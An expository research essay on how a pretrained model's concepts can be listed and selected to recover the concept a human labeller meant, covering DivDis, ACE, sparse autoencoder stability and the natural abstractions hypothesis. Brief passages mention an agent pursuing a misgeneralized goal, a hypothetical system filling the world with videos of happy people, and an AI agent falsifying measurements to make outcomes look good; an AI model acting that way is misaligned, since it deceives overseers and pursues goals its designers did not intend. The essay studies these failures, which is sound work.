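# Natural abstractions and whether a pretrained model's concepts are enough to find the one a human meant

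## Background: listing what a label could mean

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Engineers usually train one by supervised learning, in which people label a set of examples and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The labelers have a rule in mind, the intended concept, which also applies to cases not yet seen. The labels record only how that rule applies to the examples. If several rules agree on every example, the labels cannot show which one was intended, and a classifier that has learned the wrong rule will look faultless until it is tested on a case where the rules differ.

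One remedy starts with a pretrained model, a network trained on a large general dataset, whose internal features engineers reuse for new tasks. They use the model to list candidate concepts that all fit the labels. A person then picks one, or a few more labels narrow the list to one. The remedy fails if the list doesn't include the intended concept.

### Why labels leave the concept open

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduce the problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with a well-known case from hospital data. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to find the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the people for whom a diagnosis matters. The same problem occurs with goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment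 in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. For an example involving preferences, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, imagine a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet as well as it fits a preference for small classes, though people assume that class size played a part.

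Lee and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected error of a classifier $f$ on cases drawn from the training distribution $p$. The classifiers that do well there form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ holds every classifier the network could become and $\varepsilon$ is small. All members of the set give nearly the same answers on cases from $p$. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore does not help, and neither does the usual precaution of holding some of it back as a test.

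The set of labellings that fit the training data can be enormous. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that if a network is flexible enough to represent any labelling, the training data constrain its answers only on the training cases. With $q$ categories and $n$ new cases, $q^n$ labellings of the new cases remain possible. For two categories and a hundred new photographs, that is $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Most of these labellings are meaningless, and ordinary training never arrives at them, because every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some rules over others. Neural networks tend towards simple rules, which are often wrong.

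### The tank experiment

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, retells an apocryphal story about the Pentagon. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs of trees with and without tanks hiding among them. It told the two groups apart perfectly, but its answers on new photographs were random. Eventually someone noticed that all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the colour of the sky.

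Leask and colleagues then turned the story into a real experiment, with the weather reversed. They collected images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune (further train) CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained to match images with captions. The resulting classifier separated the training images perfectly. They then gave it unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, and ranked these by how confident the classifier was that they showed a tank. The classifier no longer separated the two groups cleanly, and many images on the "tank" side had no tank in them.

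Their algorithm searched for other features that could explain the original labels and returned a second hypothesis with its own classifier. To find out what the two hypotheses meant, Leask and colleagues looked for the unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagreed most, those that the first labelled as tanks and the second as forests, and the reverse. Two images were enough, in effect a bright, empty forest and a tank in dim light. Anyone can say which one should count as a tank without knowing anything about neural networks. The second classifier sorted the unlabelled images correctly.

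The experiment is weak evidence. The company's post gives no error rates and doesn't describe the algorithm, and when a reader asked for technical details, the reply referred to a forthcoming paper. "Tank" is also an easy case, since a model trained on captioned pictures has very likely processed many examples of it. The experiment does illustrate the procedure clearly, with a list of two possible meanings and a question that a person can answer at a glance.

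### Splintering and extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed more general terms for such failures. They say model splintering occurs when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another. Concept extrapolation repairs this by carrying the concept over into the new model. If the concept is a value, a preference or an agent's goal, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation.

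Physics has examples of both easy and hard repairs to concepts. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong observes that the concept of energy after relativity differed from the earlier one but was clearly continuous with it. The original concept of temperature has two successors. One is the physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the other is the sensation of heat and cold that people started from. A list of extrapolations may therefore have one sensible entry or several.

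The tank case involves a distribution shift, meaning that the cases met in use differ from those seen in training, but it involves no new physics. Armstrong places distribution shifts and changes in physics on one continuum. At one end, someone paints a car a new colour and it is obviously still a car. At the other end, the whole description of the world changes, and it may be quite unclear what to do with the old concept.

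Armstrong's worry about powerful AI systems comes from the same ambiguity. Suppose that designers train a system on videos of happy people, as examples of what it should bring about. "Make humans happy" fits these data, but "make videos of happy humans" fits them perfectly, because the data contain only videos. A capable system with the second goal might fill the world with videos. Armstrong nevertheless expects the first goal to be easy to find, because any learner with a good model of the world can use the idea that the videos show real people, and fitting the data to those people is far easier than fitting them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. Even if he is right that the intended goal will appear on the list of candidates, someone must still pick it out.

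### Two steps, and several ways to take the first

The procedure's listing step produces a concept inventory, which is a finite list of candidate concepts and any rules for combining them. Its selection step uses labels or a person's answers to pick one concept. Researchers have built inventories in very different ways.

A language model can list candidate meanings for a label. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), the language model proposes a concept to replace one already in use, and the method accepts or rejects the swap based on how much it improves or worsens the fit to the labels. According to the paper, a language model that has not seen the data proposes many irrelevant concepts. But if it sees all the data before proposing, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so every proposal passes, including bad ones.

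Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and tie the words to a model's representation, the vector of numbers it computes for an input. Their language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each, and condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. It then judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number representation that best reproduces these judgements. People can read what the model has inferred about their tastes and correct it. In pre-registered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, a preference model restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random directions. People's corrections could improve its predictions. The named dimensions account for only 14 to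 17 per cent of the variation between options in three of the four domains tested, and 6 per cent in the fourth. Much of the remaining variation may be nothing that anybody cares about, but we can't tell from these figures whether the dimensions leave out a reason that mattered to someone.

Candidates may also come from inside the model, with no one naming them beforehand. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a vector $z$, often longer than $x$, and then rebuilds $x$ from it as $\hat{x}$. A common version, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe, minimises

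$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises differences between the input and its reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so only a few features are active for each input. In practice, many of these features match a single recognisable idea, such as the Byzantine Empire or complaints that Congress has done nothing. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method for turning such features into hypotheses about a label, which it credits to Rajiv Movva and colleagues. The method encodes the texts, uses a statistical model to choose the features that best predict the label, and has a language model describe what the texts that strongly activate each chosen feature have in common.

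Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts a researcher could not have specified, but concede that they are often poor at detecting concepts already known. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on the sparse features did no better than classifiers built on the original representation. They explain that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the representation contains less information than the original. So a concept can be present in a model's representation but missing from the list of concepts made from it.

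### Classifiers made to disagree

The tank experiment belongs to another family of methods, which train several classifiers on the same labels and train them to disagree on unlabelled data. Armstrong illustrates what the unlabelled data contribute with images of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", and images of a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds, because every curve of every digit predicts the label. The distinction between top and bottom is the useful one to list if the unlabelled images mix zeros with ones, but a different distinction is useful if they mix left halves with right halves.

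Lee and colleagues published an influential method of this kind, DivDis, in 2022. It trains one shared network with several output layers, or heads, each acting as a classifier $f_i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i E(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for getting labelled examples wrong. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ on the unlabelled cases,

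$$I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It reaches zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues preferred this to a plain reward for disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees everywhere and still relies on the same feature. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, which stops a head from calling every new case a cow.

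To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' answers differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to distinguish a head that classifies by animal from one that classifies by background.

The main test used Waterbirds-CC, a dataset whose training images show waterbirds only against water and land birds only against land. Two-headed DivDis scored 82.4 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two classifiers. With four labels from the new distribution, it also beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128.

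### ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, found that this design makes a hidden assumption about what they call the mix rate, the share of new cases on which the candidate concepts disagree. DivDis rewards statistical independence, which implies one particular mix rate (one half for two evenly balanced concepts). D-BAT, a rival method from the same period, rewards disagreement on every case. But labels based on brightness and labels based on tanks might disagree on one photograph in ten. Both methods would then penalise the correct pair of concepts and favour heads that differ where they should agree.

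ACE (short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) asks only for a lower bound on the mix rate. For two heads with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, its penalty on the unlabelled cases is

$$\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{i \in T_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x_i,\theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i,\theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{j \in T_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x_j,\theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_j,\theta_2)\big].$$

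Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for giving a label low probability, and $T_{01}$ holds the $k_{01}$ cases that the first head is currently most inclined to label 0 and the second head 1. $T_{10}$ holds the cases with those labels reversed. Training treats these provisional labels as true, updates the heads, and then chooses the cases again. With a lower bound of 0.1, split evenly between the two groups, a batch of 64 unlabelled images supplies three cases to each. Small accidental differences between the heads thus grow into distinct concepts. ACE does not push the heads apart on the rest of the batch, so they can still agree there.

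Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above but badly at lower rates. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, where some training birds appear against the wrong background, ACE with the 0.5 bound recovered the background concept with 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.9 for DivDis. The two methods had similar accuracy on the bird concept. Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on measurement tampering, where a classifier must distinguish good outcomes from those that only look good because an AI agent has falsified the measurements. ACE beat the simple baselines by a wide margin on one of the two datasets, but an existing specialised technique did best on both.

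These scores are better evidence about listing than about selection, because in the mix-rate comparison the researchers used the test labels to match each head to a concept. The datasets also make listing easier, since each contains two clear human concepts by design and the network has two heads. Daniels and colleagues themselves warn that heads can learn to disagree over some unrelated feature while still fitting the training labels.

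Benoit and colleagues show that disagreement among hypotheses does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. They prove that for $n$ new cases there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most half the cases, and none of which does better than chance. In their experiments with DivDis and D-BAT, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the features came from the second-best pretrained model instead of the best. Longer lists of hypotheses did not make up the difference. With the second-best model on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent with either two or five hypotheses. Selection cannot make up for a poor list either, since it can only choose a hypothesis that is already on it.

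Something about the pretrained features must therefore favour the concepts people have in mind. ACE tends to draw its boundaries through sparsely populated regions of the representation, and Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the hypothesis that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to a wide range of learners. This leaves open when we can expect the intended concept to be on the list, and whether convergence, the tendency of different learners to arrive at the same concepts, is the condition for it.

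## When a list of concepts is good enough

A listed concept rarely matches the intended one on every conceivable case, and it doesn't need to. What counts is how often the two disagree on the cases that will come up. Write $h^*$ for the intended concept, $H$ for the inventory and $p'$ for the distribution of new cases. The inventory covers the intended concept to within $e$ if

$$\min_{h \in H}\; \Pr_{x \sim p'}\big[h(x) \ne h^*(x)\big] \le e .$$

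A list has coverage if at least one of its concepts agrees with the intended concept on all but a share $e$ of the new cases, even if the others are useless. Coverage doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell which concept is the good one, so it is a property of the listing step alone.

### The gardener's weeds

Suppose a gardener labels the plants in her front bed as weeds or not weeds. The only self-sown plants there are dandelions, and she wants them all gone. A pretrained model supplies two concepts that fit her labels perfectly, "dandelion" and "self-sown plant".

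She then takes over a second garden with 1,000 plants, 240 of which she would want to remove. "Self-sown plant" covers those 240, but also 60 self-sown poppies she wants to keep, so it is wrong on 6 per cent of the plants. "Dandelion" covers only 90 of the 240, so it misses 150 and is wrong on 15 per cent. If she can tolerate mistakes on at most 5 per cent of the plants, the list fails because neither of its two concepts is accurate enough.

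Adding "poppy" to the list, with a rule that allows "A and not B", repairs it, because "self-sown and not a poppy" marks exactly the 240 plants. But her neighbour dislikes poppies and would clear all 300 self-sown plants. For him, the repaired concept is wrong on 60 plants and "self-sown plant" is correct. People differ in what they mean by a word, so a list that covers one person's concept may not cover another's.

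Coverage also depends on the garden and the tolerance. If the garden had only 20 self-sown poppies, "self-sown plant" would be wrong on about 2 per cent of the plants, and the original list would pass. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the original list would pass even with 60 poppies, and she would lose all of them. A plain error rate counts a lost poppy and an overlooked thistle equally, so the errors need weights when some mistakes are worse than others.

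### Four conditions

The intended concept can be lost at several points between the model and the final choice. First, the model must encode the concept, meaning its representation must contain the information needed to apply it. If the photographs a model learns from never show how a plant got there, its representation can't distinguish a self-sown foxglove from a planted one, and no method of listing concepts will recover the difference. Researchers usually check for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained on the representation using labels for the concept. But someone who needs a list of candidates doesn't yet know which concept to label.

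The method must also extract the concept as an entry on the list. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found several reasons why a sparse autoencoder may miss a concept. The concept may not correspond to a single direction in the representation. The autoencoder may allow too many or too few features to be active at once. The training data may contain too few examples of a rare concept, or the encoder may inaccurately compute the features for each input. In one synthetic experiment they cite, where the researchers knew the true features, raising the number of active features from 20 to 50 cut the share recovered from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent.

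An entry can also miss cases that fit its description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a feature for words that start with L. It may not activate on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" activates instead. Researchers call this absorption. The model still has the information that "lion" starts with L, even though the feature for L words is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

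If no single entry matches the concept, the rules of the list may still allow someone to build it by combining entries, as with "self-sown and not a poppy". Even ordinary concepts may need this. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a short list and a long list of features from CLIP, the model used in the tank experiment. One feature for golden retrievers on the short list corresponded to six on the long list, which responded to such things as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. With the long list, someone who means "golden retriever" may need to join several entries with "or".

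Tests on known concepts give a rough idea of how well single entries do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one configuration with the full training data, the best single feature for each test concept gave the right answer about 80 per cent of the time on average. If we treat this as a measure of coverage, $e$ is about 20 per cent, four times what the gardener would accept, though the list may cover some concepts very well. Combining features helps somewhat. Choi and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 text classification tasks, using features from their own list. For the language model Pythia-160M, the average chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose from 73 per cent with the best feature to 78 per cent with the best five.

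Finally, selection must pick the right concept from the list. In the second garden, this requires a question about a self-sown poppy. If none of the photographs available for questions shows one, no question can distinguish "self-sown plant" from "self-sown and not a poppy", even though one of them is exactly what she wants.

### The price of a longer list

A list can be made rich enough that it's bound to include the intended concept, but someone then has to find that concept in the list. A yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so identifying one of $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ answers.

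| What the list contains | Number of candidates | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single concepts | $10^4$ | about 13 |
| Any three of them joined by "and" | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ | about 37 |
| The same, where each may carry a "not" | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | about 40 |
| Every Boolean function of 20 features | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | about a million |

The first three rows are encouraging. Three-way combinations make the list more than ten million times longer but add only about 24 answers, for a total of 37, which would take a person an afternoon at most. These are best-case figures because they assume that some question always splits the candidates evenly and that the person never makes a mistake.

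The last row is different in kind, even though it starts from 20 features instead of 10,000. Twenty yes-or-no features can occur in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a Boolean function assigns a yes or a no to each combination, in any pattern. If the gardener has labelled plants with $m$ different combinations, $2^{1{,}048{,}576-m}$ functions fit her labels. For any combination she has not labelled, exactly half of those functions assign yes and half assign no. Because the list includes every concept that depends only on these features, even a million labelled combinations would give her no information about the next one.

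A good ranking of the candidates can reduce the number of questions needed to find the right one. If a method gives each candidate $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before any questions, well-chosen questions can find $h$ in roughly $\log_2(1/P(h))$ answers. A concept with a probability of one in a thousand then takes about ten, however many unlikely candidates follow it. The method can therefore allow rich rules for combining concepts, as long as the concepts people tend to mean come near the front of the ranking. That ranking has to come from something other than the labels.

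### What longer lists brought in practice

Benoit and colleagues separated listing from selection in their experiments. They tested DivDis and D-BAT with an oracle that always picked the best classifier on the list, so the accuracy lost with the second-best pretrained model came from worse coverage.

In their tests, using more than two hypotheses never meaningfully improved results and sometimes made them worse. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in 65 categories, DivDis scored 54.6 per cent with three hypotheses and 53.1 with five. Its performance also fell when Benoit and colleagues used as many as 64.

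They also couldn't tell beforehand which pretrained model would produce a good list. They tried ranking the models by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but the top-ranked model did much worse than the best choice in every case. In another experiment, they kept the labelled images the same and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2 per cent using a simple fully connected network and 56.7 using a ResNet, a network designed for images. With the other set, the simple network scored 55.4 and the ResNet 77.0. Guessing would score 50, so switching from the first set to the second made the simple network nearly useless and the ResNet useful.

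These experiments used image models that are now old, and ACE, which came later, works with a wider range of unlabelled data. But it is still difficult to get a network to learn diverse features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that stops a network from settling on the simplest feature in a toy task, where each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. The method failed on harder tasks and larger networks.

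Longer lists have done better in predicting people's preferences. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, trained one network with 100 heads to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Their method, HyRe, doesn't pick a single head. It takes a few labelled examples from the new user or task and gives head $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-L_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j)},$$

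where $L_k$ is that head's total error on the examples. The final prediction is the weighted average of the heads, which is itself a rule of combination. With as few as one to five examples, HyRe improved accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 personalisation tasks. The training data came from many people with conflicting preferences, and this may be why 100 heads were worth having here when Benoit's team found no use for more than two. Their labels had one right answer per image.

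Like any other method of selection, HyRe is limited by the options it starts with. Lee, Williams and colleagues state that reweighting the heads cannot recover a target that no mixture of them can express. On judgements of harmlessness, an equal-weight average of the heads was right 50.9 per cent of the time, and reweighting raised this to 57.7 per cent. A model fine-tuned directly on harmlessness data reached 73.3 per cent, though the small number of examples may explain part of the gap.

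### The same model, a different list

Sparse autoencoders can extract tens of thousands of features from one model, which seems to avoid the problem of short lists. Peng and colleagues describe work that used such features to explain which news headlines attract readers. These hypotheses reached statistical significance more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. But an autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a different seed produces a different list, whether the intended concept appears depends partly on chance.

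To measure how often this happens, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each feature has a direction in the model's representation, so they compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both its input weights and its output weights matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per list, the two runs shared 42 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with 131,000 features per list, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

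Some of the unshared features were sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A lawyer who had that kind of citation in mind would have found the concept on only one of the two lists.

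Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Also on Pythia-160M, they obtained an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features from different runs. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average similarity is a less strict measure than the share of features above a cut-off. Song's team also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results and used lists half as long, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as lists grow.

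Even in these favourable conditions, consistency depended on how common a feature was. The most frequent features had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on synthetic data in which groups of true features differed in frequency. When the autoencoder had too few entries to represent all the features, the number of entries for a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. A group half as common as another would therefore get little more than a third as many entries, so rare concepts get less than their proportionate share of the list.

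In the largest study of the problem so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable with ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

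The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the autoencoder's reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour as a whole, but less so for someone looking for a rare concept.

The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the representation in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. A typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because any two non-parallel directions in a plane can serve as its axes. In such a case, the model encodes the concept every time, but the extraction method divides up the region differently.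 A rule that allows weighted sums of entries could rebuild the concept from any of the lists, though finding the weights would take extra labels.

The usual test of an autoencoder, how well it reconstructs the model's activity, doesn't reveal any of this. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was nearly as good after 5 million tokens, but for one common design only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched those of the fully trained version, rising to 29 per cent after 50 million tokens. One loose match paired a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

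Readable descriptions don't guarantee that features reflect something the model learned, either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the features still received descriptions that scored well, but hardly any features recurred across seeds.

Choi and colleagues proposed the most recent remedy. An ordinary autoencoder computes all its features for an input in a single pass, and they suspected that errors in this step make training runs diverge. Their method instead finds the best feature values for each input by repeated optimisation, which takes more computing time. Across four small models, it raised the average similarity between runs to 0.84, about 18 per cent above the average of six existing methods but only 2 per cent above the best of them. They have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

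*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that if runs disagree with one another, they must also be poor at recovering any true set of features. That holds if the aim is to recover one correct list with nothing extra. Coverage requires less, because each list needs only one good entry for the intended concept and the rest can vary. Song and colleagues showed this by giving autoencoders 160 entries for 80 true features. The lists matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because the spare entries differed from run to run. With 80 entries for 800 true features, the two similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60. They think real language models resemble the second case, because a large body of text contains far more concepts than any list so far has entries. If they are right, disagreement between runs usually means that each run has missed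 something.

One response is to pool the lists from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, then removed near-duplicates and kept the features most likely to recur. The resulting list was much more stable and reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as before. But trimming the pool discards features that turn up in only a few runs, which might include the lawyer's citations. Keeping everything from nine runs would make the list at most nine times as long, so selecting a concept would take three or four more answers.

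## Natural, convergent and merely shared concepts

Pooling lists helps only if the model has formed the intended concept. Whether it forms the concepts people use depends partly on where those concepts come from.

A natural abstraction is a low-dimensional summary (one made of only a few numbers) that the structure of the world makes useful, so a wide range of capable learners would use it whatever their senses or goals. A convergent abstraction is a concept that learners agree on because their data, tasks and constraints are alike, whether or not the structure of the world favours it. A concept is merely shared when one person and one model both happen to have it, which is no evidence that another model will.

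Calling a concept natural is a claim about nearly all capable learners, calling it convergent is a claim about similar learners, and calling it merely shared is a claim about just two learners, so the claims get weaker in that order. Even a natural concept can be absent from a particular model if the model is too small to learn it or its training data didn't cover the subject.

Temperature is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but predicting whether a balloon will swell takes only a few numbers, and temperature is one of them. An engineer from another planet would need it too, even if they couldn't feel heat.

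It is less certain that every learner will form the concept "apple". Apples resemble one another in so many ways that any learner who deals with fruit will probably group them together, but a learner who never encounters fruit or has no interest in it won't.

Money exists only because people treat things such as metal coins as money. Once they do, anyone trying to predict their behaviour needs the concept.

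"Weed" is the least convergent of these concepts. The gardener and her neighbour have the same senses and look at the same plants, yet they disagree about whether poppies are weeds. Gardeners converge on what counts as a weed only if they want the same plants. A model could still share the gardener's concept, perhaps because it learned from people with her tastes.

### From grue to natural kinds

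Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the world's structure makes some concepts more natural than others. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Given some future date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

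Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. Goodman favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in predictions that came true. This makes the preference a fact about speakers and their history.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people and animals are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection favoured those whose sense of similarity led to correct predictions. This explains why the inborn groupings work for finding food and avoiding predators, but they needn't be the groupings that matter most in physics. Quine's example was colour, which dominates human judgements of similarity but matters little in the universe at large.

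In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis treats naturalness as a feature of the world. Things that share a natural property really are alike, and some properties are more natural than others. Lewis also used this to explain meaning: if several properties fit the way people use a word, the word refers to the most natural of them. This rule ranks the candidates, but it can pick the wrong one. The gardener meant "self-sown and not a poppy", but "self-sown plant" is surely more natural.

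Richard Boyd's account of kinds suits messier concepts. He described a kind such as a biological species as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, with no single property being essential. Common ancestry keeps the properties of apples together, so someone who sees an apple's skin can predict its seeds.

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré argues that there are many equally real ways of sorting things into kinds, and that they serve different purposes. A botanist puts onions and garlic in one genus, while a cook needs to tell them apart. If Dupré is right, there are more real classifications than any one learner will use, so a person's concept could be real and still be absent from a model that learned for another purpose.

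### Wentworth's hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, turned the idea that the world supplies our concepts into a testable hypothesis. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that a short summary of a system contains everything about it that is relevant far away. The second is that a wide variety of learners converge on roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

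To put the first part in symbols, let $X$ be the complete state of some system, $Y$ the state of something far away, and $S(X)$ a summary of the system. The summary is sufficient if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid S(X)).$$

Someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about $Y$ from the remaining details of $X$. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

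Most details stop mattering at a distance because noise wipes them out. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth gives the example of perfectly elastic balls on a billiard table, where each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction. If errors in position grow at the same rate, a one-nanometre error reaches a metre after about thirty collisions. By then, nobody can say where the balls are. The total energy, the number of balls and the size of the table haven't changed, so a useful summary contains these.

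Wentworth has proved a more general result, the telephone theorem, for worlds in which things directly influence only their neighbours. According to the theorem, information stays relevant over a very long distance only if each step along the way preserves it almost perfectly. The distance can be in time or along any other chain of influences.

He also tried the idea on a randomly generated network of variables. Two distant regions contained 110 variables each, but between three and ten numbers captured nearly all the information in one region about the other. This supports the claim that the world abstracts well, at least if the world resembles such networks. It can't show that the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

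The mathematics doesn't yet cover the second part, that learners converge. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of what those abstractions are. A theorem about which information survives doesn't by itself show what a learner will learn. Wentworth told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet address which learners would converge. He also conceded that it can't handle mathematical concepts such as a group, though he considers them clearly natural.

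His best-known argument for convergence starts from how babies learn words. A baby who is shown an apple and hears "apple" once or twice soon understands the word. If the candidate meanings were all the Boolean functions of a million-bit image, finding the right one by elimination would take about $2^{1,000,000}$ examples. The baby must therefore start with a strong sense of what sort of thing a word could mean, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from.

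The argument shows that people consider only a tiny share of the possible concepts, and that they consider much the same ones. But the baby and the parent have the same kind of brain, so Quine's explanation works just as well. To show that the world explains this, the argument would need a learner very different from us that still learns "apple" after one or two examples.

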